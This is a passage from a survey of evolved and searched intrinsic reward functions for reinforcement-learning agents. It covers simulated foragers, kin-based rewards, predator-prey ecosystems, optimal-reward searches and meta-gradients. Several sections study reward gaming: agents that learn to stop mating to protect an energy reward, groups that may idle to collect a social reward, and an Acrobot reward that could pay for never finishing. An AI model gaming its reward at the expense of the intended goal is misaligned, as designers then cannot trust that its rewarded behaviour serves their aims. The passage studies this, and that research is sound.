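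The errors helped because the direct-choice learning rule treats any rating above 0.5 as a success and anything else as a failure, so no state can count as neutral. An agent in state 12 can't reach a good state. Two of its actions lead to state 13, which is bad, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. The evaluator overrates state 14, so the agent learns to go there and avoids state 13. If the evaluator had rated neutral states at exactly 0.5, the learning rule would have punished all four actions equally. The reward suits this particular learner, as expected from Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward function.

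World-modelling agents' predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations, even though each agent trained on what really happened. One agent's model predicted that the first binary digit would always be 1, which merges the 16 states into eight pairs. In small-world, both members of each pair have the same fitness, so the agent lost nothing by confusing them, and its evaluator had only half as many states to score. Batali and Grundy suggest that the early evaluators were poor, so selection favoured models whose errors happened to compensate for the evaluators' errors, and each network then adapted to the other's mistakes.

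The agents that followed the distorted rewards did well on fitness, so this is not gaming. However, every agent encountered all 16 states during its life, in the same world where its ancestors evolved. Batali and Grundy did not test an evolved evaluator in a world with different rules, where a preference for even-numbered states might be harmful.

### Learners that gave up mating

*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes the clearest case of gaming among these simulations. The designers chose as the reward the energy an agent gained or lost through its latest action. Evolution could change the agents' inherited decision-making but not this reward.

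The world was a grid of 200 by 200 squares with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. Each time step counted as a day, and a run lasted up to 30,000 days. Agents died when they ran out of energy or reached 7,300 days of age, and they could not mate until they were 1,000 days old. All of them started with the same decision tree, which made them look for food without distinguishing the two kinds of plants.

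Agents could choose to mate, just as they could choose to move or eat. If another agent accepted, the two produced a child, and each parent gave it a third of its current energy.

The agents learned by *SARSA*, a relative of Q-learning that keeps the same kind of estimates but corrects them by a slightly different formula:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA is named after the terms in its formula, which are state, action, reward, next state and next action. It uses the next action a′ that the agent actually takes, even if the agent chose it at random to explore, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. Griffioen and colleagues also used an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent choices, so that one reward could adjust the estimated values of several choices.

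Suppose two agents with 300 and 240 units of energy mate. They give the child 100 and 80 units, so it starts life with 180 and they keep 200 and 160. Ignoring the small amount of energy used in each time step, the total is still 540 units, and the population has gained a member. But the parents' rewards are −100 and −80. If α is 0.1 and all estimates start at zero, one mating lowers the first parent's estimated value of mating to −10. If idling uses 1 unit, one idle step lowers the estimated value of idling to only −0.1.

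A child's later success is never part of its parents' reward, so a longer life or a better learning algorithm would not change the conclusion. An agent with more energy also loses more of it when it mates, so the reward discourages mating most in the agents that have been best at finding food.

With evolution alone, the population lasted only about 1,000 steps. The agents began with ages of up to a year, so few can have been old enough to breed before the end, and selection can have had almost no effect. With learning and the energy-based reward, the population lasted much longer, but it had almost died out after 15,000 steps. The number of mating agreements fell towards zero. Agents reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was only 1,000 steps.

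Agents still had some offspring because each had to try mating before learning to avoid it, and because they sometimes acted at random. At 1,000 days of age, more than a quarter of their choices were still random.

Selection could do little to correct the problem by favouring agents with a strong inherited inclination to mate, because of how the agents combined inherited and learned preferences. The published formula appears to mean that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to l(1 + g), where l is the learned preference for that action and g the inherited one, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An inherited preference can therefore at most double the weight of an action. It has no effect if the action has a negative learned value and any alternative has a positive one, because l then counts as zero.

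The agents protected their reward by avoiding mating, at the expense of their fitness, which fits the definition of gaming the reward. Griffioen and colleagues did not plot reward against offspring for individual agents, so part of the argument is inferred from the reward formula. The fall in mating agreements is direct evidence, and because mating uses energy, there is little doubt about the cause. Still, the same reward taught the agents to conserve energy and made them last about fifteen times as long as evolution alone did.

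### A fixed reward for mating, and what it cost

Griffioen and colleagues solved this by replacing the energy loss from mating with a fixed reward. The population survived with each reward they tried: 0, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Zero was enough because every other action except eating uses energy and so has a negative reward. Larger rewards led to more mating, and the agents' choice of edible plants improved sooner with a reward of 1,000,000 than with 10,000.

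That improvement took time. For the first 1,000 steps, learners ate poisonous plants about as often as agents that only evolved, but the learners survived. Griffioen and colleagues counted the agents' actions and found that the learners often did nothing, having learned to save energy by staying idle but not which plants to eat.

Griffioen and colleagues call this a *hiding effect*, a term from Mayley's work on the costs of learning. An agent with poor inherited food choices would normally die young and leave no children. If learning keeps it alive, selection removes those inherited choices more slowly.

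To test this, they made the poison milder, so that a poisonous plant drained only as much energy as an edible one supplied. Now evolution alone could sustain the population too. Populations that only evolved came to avoid poison faster and accumulated more energy than populations whose agents also learned as individuals.

The learners also mated much less often, which complicates the comparison. This difference appeared within the first 5,000 steps, before the two populations differed in size or diet. Fewer matings produce fewer new genetic combinations for selection to act on, so evolution would slow down even without the hiding effect. Griffioen and colleagues suggest that the learners divided their effort between eating and mating, while evolution alone favoured agents that concentrated on reproduction. The experiment does not separate the effect of fewer matings from the hiding effect.

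The cap on population size, about 2,000 agents, caused another distortion. Once the agents that only evolved had reached the cap and built up huge energy stores, food no longer limited them, and selection favoured those that spent their time mating. Their choice of plants then got worse again. The hiding effect also helped in the harsher world, where quickly weeding out poor foragers would have wiped out the population.

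### A reward that counts copies of genes

The mating reward repaired one gap between reward and fitness. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to close the gap altogether, by writing a reward that would make a learner spread its genes. They needed no outer loop to search for it. Their reward compares an agent's genes with those of everyone alive. If each agent has N genes, the kinship of agents i and j is

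k(i, j) = (number of genes on which i and j agree) / N

At each step of its life, agent i receives

r = Σ k(i, j), summed over every agent j alive at the next step, including i itself

An agent with two children, each sharing half its genes, receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step. On its last step it receives a final reward, which adds up the same sum of kinship for every step after its death, with later steps discounted by γ. If the two children lived forever and had no offspring, the final reward at γ = 0.9 would be (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

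Computing the final reward exactly would require continuing the simulation after each death. In a world that can feed 100 agents, keeping the error to at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 takes 88 more steps. Abrantes and colleagues instead approximate the reward with an average, weighted by kinship, of the estimates of future reward that the dead agent's surviving relatives already have.

Under this reward, a parent that gave up a third of its energy would gain a child that adds to the parent's reward for as long as both live, and to the parent's final reward after that. Abrantes and colleagues did not run the mating experiment, but their formula rewards a parent for its children, which the energy-based reward did not.

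They tested it on a 50-by-50 grid with five founding agents. In the simpler version, agents cloned themselves without mutation, so two agents were either identical or unrelated. An agent ate one unit of food per step, could reproduce between the ages of 5 and 40, and died after age 50. It could attack its neighbours, and received half the food of any it killed. Agents could see how closely related their neighbours were.

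The agents' behaviour went through four stages. At first, they learned to survive and attacked everyone they met. They then became good enough at gathering food to reproduce, and because they now had relatives nearby, violence within families peaked. Next, they learned to spare their relatives, and average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. Lifespans became shorter, but the population grew.

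A 41-year-old agent with 16 units of food illustrates why. It can't have more children. If it lives to 50 and finds no more food, it eats nine units and the other seven are lost. If a young relative eats it now, the relative receives eight of the ten units a newborn needs. The old agent gives up at most nine steps at a reward of 1 each, while a single extra clone could live for 50 steps and have clones of its own.

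Abrantes and colleagues prevented attacks within one family to check that the killings helped it. This made the family smaller in the fourth stage, but larger earlier, before the agents had learned which relatives to eat.

Reward and fitness rise together here, so the cannibalism doesn't meet the definition of gaming, even though it looks like it. The agents were rewarded for copies of their genes, and they acted to increase that reward. A designer who wanted peaceful families would have to object to the fitness measure itself.

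In a second version, agents had 32 genes and needed a partner to reproduce. The founders' genes survived better as training went on, and fertile agents seemed to gather in one region of the map to find mates.

To speed up training, the runs shown in the main plot of the four stages and the experiments with two parents used a substitute reward, which counts the food that relatives collect instead of the relatives themselves. The four stages also appeared with the original reward in the cloning world, though less smoothly. The substitute works because larger families gather more food in these worlds, but it reintroduces a gap between reward and fitness that an agent could exploit.

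Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that adjusts a policy's weights directly. The learners formed larger populations, lived longer and had more births than the agents evolved with CMA-ES. When families of both kinds shared a world, the learners consistently drove the CMA-ES families to extinction. But CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where the competitors keep changing, and both methods had to use a small network because CMA-ES becomes slow with large ones.

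The reward is also available only in a simulation. The program must know every living agent's genes at every step, and the agents need some way to recognise relatives.

### Evolved rewards for food and movement

Griffioen and colleagues had suggested putting the mating reward into the genome so that evolution could set its size. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, gave evolution this kind of control over two other rewards. Their agents receive

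r = w_food × (food items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

at every step. A child inherits both weights from its single parent, with random changes, and keeps them for life.

No one scores these agents. Each has a store of energy. Its chance of dying rises with age and falls with energy, and its chance of having a child rises with energy. A birth takes 40% of the parent's energy, more than the third that mating took in the earlier experiment. But the loss does not count in the reward, and the agent can't refuse to give birth, so it can't learn to stop reproducing in the same way.

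The food weight evolved to be positive, as expected. The movement weight evolved to be either strongly positive or slightly negative. A negative weight makes sense as a kind of fatigue, because an agent uses 0.001 units of energy per step at rest and about 0.002 to 0.003 when it moves. A food item supplies 1 unit, so an agent that moves constantly needs two or three times as much food as one that stays still.

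Kanagawa and Doya found the positive weights surprising, because such weights can make an agent too active to forage efficiently. The weights may help because a young agent rewarded for moving comes across food sooner and can start learning from it.

Scarcer food, or food that moved from place to place, led to smaller rewards for movement. Too much food stopped the evolution of rewards, presumably because agents with poor rewards could also survive. When Kanagawa and Doya added foods that gave only 0.2 units or drained 0.4, the reward weights for these foods were unstable, while the weight for normal food remained steady. Selection seems to determine a reward precisely only when a wrong value has serious consequences.

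### Fear, company and a liking for pits

In a later simulation study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators that also learn and evolve. The reward function has two more weights, one for seeing prey and one for seeing predators. Each is multiplied by 0.1 and by the closeness of the nearest such animal, from 0 when none is in range to 1 at contact. A negative weight for predators acts as fear, and a positive weight for other prey acts as a liking for company. The weights begin near zero, and every newborn learns its behaviour from scratch.

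Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. In five runs under the standard conditions, eating became rewarding for both species, and movement became rewarding for prey. In some runs most prey disliked the sight of predators, but in two of the five a positive reward weight for predators prevailed, along with a strong liking for other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected these animals well enough to make individual fear unnecessary.

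One run supports this idea. After about 5 million steps, its prey split into two lineages. One had mostly positive weights for predators and lived in larger groups, while the other was fearful and solitary, and turned away from predators more sharply. The two coexisted for millions of steps, until the fearful lineage came to outnumber the other between steps 8 and 9 million.

The weights also changed with the environment:

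| Condition | Prey rewards | Predator rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with larger mouths, which catch prey more easily | More fear, more liking for company, a weaker food reward | A lower reward for eating, even below zero |
| More food for the prey | Less fear, with most prey drawn to predators | Larger rewards for eating and for seeing prey |
| Less food for the prey | Fear about the same, less liking for company | Smaller rewards for eating and for movement |
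| Pits instead of predators | A liking for pits and a dislike of company | No predators |

More food led to more predators and slightly fewer prey, with the average number of prey falling from 375 at the lowest supply to 342 at the highest. But fear became less common in the world with the most food, so the number of predators alone does not determine how much fear evolves.

The negative eating reward is the oddest result, since predators that don't eat die. Kanagawa and Doya propose that it prevents overhunting. In one run with large-mouthed predators, the rewards for eating and for seeing prey were both high just before the prey population collapsed and the predators died out. But a greedy predator gets the extra meal for itself, while all predators share the later shortage, so selection within a population should usually favour greed. Large-mouthed predators may instead have caught enough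 prey without much desire to eat, and their eating weight could have drifted over fifty generations with large mutations.

Kanagawa and Doya also excluded runs that ended in extinction from their comparisons. They left out one of six runs with large mouths and eight of thirteen with the highest food supply. If greedy predators tend to wipe out their prey and then die out themselves, predators in the remaining runs will show restraint even if selection within each population favoured greed.

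In the version without predators, an agent lost 10 units of energy when it hit a pit, as much as ten food items supply. Agents still evolved a positive reward for seeing pits in all five runs that avoided extinction. Kanagawa and Doya think this happened because food accumulated around the pits, where agents ate less of it. Some agents survived three or four collisions, so the extra food could outweigh the risk. In the run whose deaths they mapped, many agents died close to a pit.

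The sight of a pit thus signaled food, and like the forager's taste for sweetness, it would mislead the agents if the food moved elsewhere. Kanagawa and Doya did not test evolved weights after moving the food or in any other new environment.

The form of the reward also makes gaming possible. An agent here receives a reward at every step for what it sees, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents received one only when their evaluation changed. If its weights for eating and for seeing other prey are equal, looking at a neighbour at a closeness of 0.5 for 20 steps gives as much reward as eating one food item. An agent could collect this reward by standing still beside another agent. Kanagawa and Doya excluded agents near the walls when they measured group size, because inactive groups tended to collect there. These groups may have been gaming their social reward, but the published results don't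 include how much reward such agents received or how many children they had.

Agents in all these simulations keep the same reward function for life, so only their descendants can correct a harmful one. In the simplified ecosystem of *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, however, reward functions change while the creatures learn. The population abandoned a behaviour that was rewarding at first but proved harmful, without outside intervention. Batali and Grundy's regress argument still applies, since whatever changes the reward functions needs a criterion that the creatures have not learned.

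## Searching for the best reward for a limited agent

In Kanagawa and Doya's ecosystems, selection shaped the rewards without anyone calculating a fitness score. Singh and colleagues calculate fitness explicitly and define the *optimal reward function* r* as the candidate whose agents reach the highest average fitness.

### A short proof and its conditions

Let J(r) be the average fitness of agents that learn from reward r in environments drawn from P. The best reward, r*, has the highest J in the candidate set R, so if R contains the fitness-based reward r_F, then J(r*) ≥ J(r_F).

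The proof is very general because it assumes nothing about how the agent learns or about its environment, but it doesn't show whether the best reward gives any advantage. It also covers only the exact best candidate and exact averages. A real search estimates J from a limited number of lifetimes, and the candidate with the highest estimate among thousands may have scored well by chance. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, reduced this risk in a planning experiment by selecting rewards on runs of 10,000 steps and then measuring the selected rewards over 200,000 steps in 200 trials. The proof does not cover environments outside P, and *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which agents exploited a reward for satiation through a reset action.

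An unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward other than r_F. Whatever its reward and algorithm, an agent amounts to a rule that maps its past observations and actions to its next action. If r_F already leads the agent to the best possible rule, no other reward can lead it to a better one. Sorg and colleagues state this as a conjecture, but it follows directly if "unlimited" means that the agent finds the best rule.

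So any gain has to come from a shortcoming of the agent. It may die before it has finished learning, lack the memory to know where it has already looked, plan only a few steps ahead, or be unable to see the food. A suitable reward can get such an agent to do something useful when it could not have worked out the benefit itself. Sorg and colleagues recommend that designers often give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own and suit the agents' particular limits.

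This differs from *reward shaping*, an older technique in which a designer adds hints that leave the best policy unchanged. For a Q-learner, such hints are equivalent to different starting estimates, which learning gradually erases. Singh and colleagues note that a limited agent may never reach the best policy, so it may need a reward that changes its behaviour permanently.

### What a drink is worth

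The first experiment takes place in the food-and-water world, a 6-by-6 grid. Eating keeps hunger away for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent is a Q-learner that lives for 75,000 steps.

Of the 3,240 reward tables that Singh and colleagues tried, this one came out best:

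| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses an extra 0.04 for every step it spends thirsty. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, so it saves the agent about 0.4 in penalties. A meal raises the reward by about 0.5 for one step. Under this reward, a drink is therefore almost as valuable as a meal, although only the meal adds fitness. Agents with this reward learned to walk back and forth between the two corners.

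Every table that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties gave any advantage. The underfed agents described in the opening section came from tables that made relief from thirst too attractive, and the search rejected those tables.

The fitness-based rewards came in two versions. The simple version gives a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, and it did very poorly. The other version also allows a small negative reward for hunger, which changes how the agent learns but not the best policy. With a reward of −0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that never eats has a return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. The agent's estimates start near 0, so each action it tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried, and it goes on to try them all. With a reward of 0 for hunger, the agent has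 no such push to try new actions until it happens to find food. Singh and colleagues presume that this explains the poor result, and they use the better-performing version, with the negative reward, as their main baseline.

People find it hard to write a good reward for this small world by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each state, while the learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. A reward that looks reasonable for one step can then dominate the total when the agent collects it for thousands of steps. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked 11 people to choose between reward functions for the same world. Their rate of choosing functions that produced good policies rose by 41% when they could see a measure of how well each function agreed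 with a set of human preferences over behaviour.

### A reward for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper also reports a second experiment, which uses the same kind of grid and the same learning algorithm. Two of the four corners contain boxes, whose positions vary between environments but stay fixed during a life. A closed box contains prey. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, and the agent can catch the prey only by eating during that step. The box then opens fully and any uneaten prey escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness, and opening a box adds nothing.

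Singh and colleagues ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half. They tried 54,000 tables in each condition, with these winners:

| State of the agent and boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
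| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The best fitness-based rewards did not depend on the boxes. They gave 0.7 for a meal and −0.005 for each hungry step in the constant condition, and 0.5 and −0.01 in the step condition.

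Both winning tables make opening a box attractive in itself. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is negative but 0.04 higher than in any other hungry state, so the agent learns to seek that state. Both tables also give a higher reward for eating when the other box is open, which usually means the agent opened it recently.

Agents with the winning rewards ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Those with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, while the walk to the other box averages fewer than ten across the six possible arrangements. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that walking would be the better strategy. They meant the experiment as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often such a reward would help in worlds built for another purpose.

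The winning rewards beat the best fitness-based rewards in both conditions, and beat the simple fitness-based reward by a large margin. The published comparison plots fitness over a lifetime, averaged over 200 environments. The 2009 paper reports that the differences were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

In the step condition, an agent with the winning reward spends its first 10,000 steps running between empty boxes. Its reward improves while its fitness stays at zero, which would count as gaming if its life ended there. But when food appears, the agent already knows how to reach the boxes, so it starts eating at nearly its full rate. An agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Whether the early behaviour is play or gaming depends on the period over which one measures fitness, and F covers the whole life.

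Other tables did produce gaming. Their agents kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the winning reward, but did not take the time to eat after opening a box. The search ranked these tables below the winner because F gave no credit for opening boxes. Under the winning table for the constant condition, skipping a meal also earns less reward. If the other box is open, eating from a half-open box brings 0.7, while walking away brings −0.01.

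The best reward differed between the two conditions, even though the agent and the layout of the world were the same. In the step condition, it favored opening a box over other hungry states by much less. A large reward for opening might have built a habit in the foodless half that was harder to change later, though Singh and colleagues do not test this. Individual entries in the reward tables may also differ by chance, since several of the 54,000 tables could have had almost the same fitness.

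### Worms that the agent cannot see

The agent in the third experiment is the worm hunter from the opening section, which sees a worm only when the two are on the same square. Its grid has three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. One worm is at the right-hand end of a corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two corridors.

This agent plans instead of using Q-learning. It counts how often each action in each situation has led to each outcome, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and computes the best policy for this model after every step. The model assumes that the present observation contains all the relevant information. This is false, because the agent could rule out some locations for the worm if it remembered which corridors it had recently visited, but it doesn't.

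Candidate rewards have the form

r = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action repeated immediately has c = 1 and brings no bonus, while one that the agent last took ten steps ago brings 0.9 β_c. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change what the agent does, so Singh and colleagues had to search only over the ratio and signs of the two weights. The winner was β_F = 0.147 and β_c = 0.989.

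With these weights, the agent earns about 60 units of reward over a lifetime from its average catch of 408.7 worms. If it had last taken each action ten steps earlier, on average, the novelty bonus over 10,000 steps would be about 8,900. So nearly all the reward comes from novelty, which adds no fitness directly. The agent still eats, because eating takes only one step and is itself rewarded. Singh and colleagues point out that without a positive β_F, the agent would eat a worm in front of it only occasionally, while exploring.

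Sorg and colleagues ran the same world for 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

Even in that much longer run, the agent averaged fewer than two worms with the fitness-based reward. With the best reward, it reached about 65% of the rate of an agent that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. Part of the remaining gap may come from the novelty bonus, which also rewards useless actions, such as walking into a wall, if the agent hasn't taken them for a while. The winning reward therefore probably encouraged some behaviour that reduced fitness, but the search still selected it because the other rewards in this family did worse.

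### How the gain depends on planning depth

The unlimited agent of the conjecture can't exist in most worlds, but Sorg and colleagues could build one for the worm corridors. They let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it planned. An agent with planning depth d chooses the action with the highest value of

Q_d(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)]

The sum is over possible next states s′, the maximum is over next actions a′, and T is the agent's estimate of how likely each next state is. Q₀ is zero everywhere. An agent with depth 3 that is six steps from the worm finds no food within its horizon, so under the fitness-based reward all its actions have a value of zero and it chooses at random. The novelty bonus leads it to squares it has not visited lately, until the worm comes within range.

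At depth 0, the reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward. From depth 8, the agent could plan its way to the worm from any square, and the fitness-based reward was as good as any other. Between these depths, the best reward helped greatly. In some cases, an agent of depth d with the best reward did at least as well as one of depth d + 2 with the fitness-based reward.

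This is the most direct evidence that rewarding an agent for things other than fitness makes up for its limits. The gain disappears when the limit is removed, even though the world and the designer's goal stay the same.

### Staying away from what the agent cannot model

In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the shortest route to the food leads through a dark room of two squares. The agent's location sensor can't tell the squares apart, so its model treats the room as a single place. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

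The searched rewards put weights on eating, on recent errors in the model's predictions, and on actions the agent had rarely tried. The best weights were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, respectively. The large negative weight made the agent avoid places where its predictions kept failing, so it took the long way around the room. The reward for rarely tried actions was included because a new agent predicts everything badly, and one that only avoided errors might never start to learn.

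Sorg and colleagues then tested the winner in a second world, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm if it takes the short route. They searched for the best reward there too, and tried each winner in both worlds. The figures are worms per step:

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Winner from the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Winner from the fan world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
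| Rounded weights (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the fan world, the dark-room reward achieved 97% of the performance of the best reward found there, and more than twice that of the fitness-based reward. It transferred well because its weights apply to the agent's prediction errors and not to particular squares. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. The two worlds also share the feature that matters here, an unpredictable spot that the agent can walk around. If the food were in such a spot, the same penalty on prediction errors could keep the agent from eating. An agent that could keep track of its position in the dark would also waste steps by taking the detour.

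### A loophole that the agents did not use

Sorg and colleagues also used a task they had not built themselves. In *Acrobot*, a standard test problem, the agent swings a two-part arm by applying force at one joint. An attempt ends when the agent raises the arm's tip above a line. Fitness is the negative of the number of time steps the agent needs for 50 attempts. The agent is a Q-learner that divides each angle and speed into k intervals, so when k is small, it treats quite different positions as the same.

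The usual reward is −1 per step. The search found that the best reward at every resolution was −0.1 + h, where h is the tip's height on a scale from −1 to 1. This reward helped at all resolutions except the coarsest, k = 2. The height guides the agent long before its first success.

The winning formula nevertheless creates an incentive to game it by never finishing. The reward is positive whenever h is above 0.1, and the attempt ends only at h = 0.5, so with no discounting (γ = 1), an agent that could keep the tip between these heights would collect more and more reward. The agents evidently did not do this for long, because they finished their 50 attempts in fewer steps than with the usual reward. The mechanics of the arm may rule it out, or these learners may not have been good enough to find it. Either way, the search would not have rejected the formula, because it scored rewards only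 by what its own agents did with them. A stronger learner might respond to the same reward differently.

### Reward functions as evolved programs

An exhaustive search over tables requires the experimenter to decide which features the reward may depend on and which values each entry may take. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used *genetic programming*, which evolves small programs by varying and selecting them. Niekum's system, PushGP, evolves programs that store intermediate results on stacks. In his experiments, each program computes a reward from some numbers that describe the agent's state.

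For example, a program could express the main part of the winning food-and-water table as "−0.01 minus 0.04 if thirsty". It could also use values between the table's preset steps, such as 0.037 or 0.043 instead of 0.04, or combine inputs in a way that no table in the original search allowed.

Niekum tested the method in the food-and-water world and selected programs by the fitness of Q-learning agents over a distribution of environments. Programs given only hunger and thirst, the same inputs as the tables, produced fitter agents than the best of the 3,240 tables. Niekum attributes the improvement to the finer range of values.

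When the programs also received the agent's two coordinates, the final result was slightly better still. This larger search was behind the smaller one until around the tenth generation, then overtook it. A program can't encode which corner has the food, because this changes from one environment to the next. But food and water are always in corners, so a program could reward the agent for going to corners in general, which may explain the small gain. Niekum prints none of the evolved programs, so this is a guess.

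He also gave some programs two or four irrelevant inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Evolution slowed only a little, which suggests that programs that ignored these inputs soon evolved. This is useful because a designer often doesn't know in advance what the reward should depend on.

In their longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector say that such a search should be especially useful for distributions of environments, worlds that change over time, and agents with short lifetimes. In his bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon describes the paper's reported gain as statistically significant but seemingly slight in the unchanging world, and larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents. This fits the explanation based on the agent's limits, because an agent with a long life in a stable world has time to learn without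 help.

There is little evidence on transfer. The programs worked across different positions of food and water, but so did the table rewards, and Niekum mentions transfer to other tasks only as a future possibility. He reports fitness but not how often the agents drank or where they spent their time. Programs that produced too much drinking would have scored badly, as such tables did, but the published results do not show whether the winners still encouraged some excess drinking.

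### Rewards that fit one learner, and the cost of finding them

Because r* depends on A, the reward the search selects may exploit quirks of the learning algorithm. The small negative reward for hunger works partly because the agent's estimates start near zero, and a learner with pessimistic starting values would benefit less. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that reward functions can overfit a learning algorithm and its settings. This close fit is deliberate in the optimal reward framework, but a designer who later replaces the learner has to repeat the search or risk losing the advantage.

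Testing every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. The box tables have seven entries, so even 54,000 candidates allow fewer than five values per entry on average, and ten values per entry would require ten million tables. Singh and colleagues limited the number of candidates by choosing values based on their earlier experience with the same boxes. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the list of candidates with a calculation that improves the agent's reward during its lifetime, using knowledge of how the agent works and the agent's own experience.

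## Learning an intrinsic reward by gradient

The online method of Sorg and colleagues worked only for agents that plan with a model of the world. A new reward changes such an agent's plans at once, so the gradient only has to pass through the planner. An agent that learns from experience responds more slowly, because a reward affects it only through the policy update after each batch of experience. The outer loop has to differentiate through that update to improve the reward by gradient.

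### The meta-gradient, worked through for a two-armed bandit

Let θ stand for the parameters of the agent's policy and η for those of the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. J_in(θ, η) is the average return in intrinsic reward, which the agent tries to increase. J_out(θ) is the average return in the task's own reward, and it serves as the fitness measure. The agent updates its policy by

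θ′ = θ + α ∇J_in(θ, η)

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and α is the step size. J_out depends on η only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

dJ_out/dη = (dJ_out/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

Here dJ_out/dθ′ is the effect of the policy on the task score, and dθ′/dη is the effect of the reward on the policy. The outer loop multiplies their product by a step size β and adds the result to η.

Take a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The agent pulls arm 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and arm 2 otherwise. Arm 1 pays 1 and arm 2 pays 0, so J_out = p. The intrinsic reward is η for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, so J_in = pη. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), and the agent's update is

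θ′ = θ + αη p(1 − p)

Initially, θ = 0, η = 0 and α = 1. The agent pulls each arm half the time, so p(1 − p) = 0.25. Its first update changes nothing, because the intrinsic reward is zero. But raising η by one unit would have raised θ′ by 0.25, and each unit of θ′ raises J_out by 0.25. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. An outer step of size 10 gives η = 0.625. The agent's next update moves θ to about 0.156, which raises the probability of pulling arm 1 from 0.50 to about 0.54.

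The meta-gradient in this bandit is positive for every η, so the outer loop would keep raising η forever. Any positive η teaches the agent to prefer arm 1, and a larger one only teaches it faster. In practice, researchers limit the reward network's output to a fixed range.

The meta-gradient also shrinks once the agent strongly prefers one arm. At θ = −4 the agent pulls the wrong arm 98% of the time, and with η = 0 the meta-gradient is about 0.0003, or 1/200 of its value at θ = 0. The method is therefore slow to correct the reward when the agent most needs a better one.

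### One agent, one task

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied this calculation to neural networks. Its agents learned by *policy gradient*, which makes actions more probable when high returns follow them. Zheng, Oh and Singh trained the policy on the task's reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward, and the reward network on the task's reward alone. Each outer step strictly requires a new episode from the updated policy, but to reduce the number of episodes needed, they reused the old one and reweighted its actions by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take them.

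Agents with a learned reward outscored ordinary agents on all 15 Atari video games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them. However, Zheng and colleagues tuned two additional settings for the learned-reward agents and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agents ran with default settings. Agents given a constant bonus for staying alive were a stronger baseline, and beat the learned-reward agents on two games.

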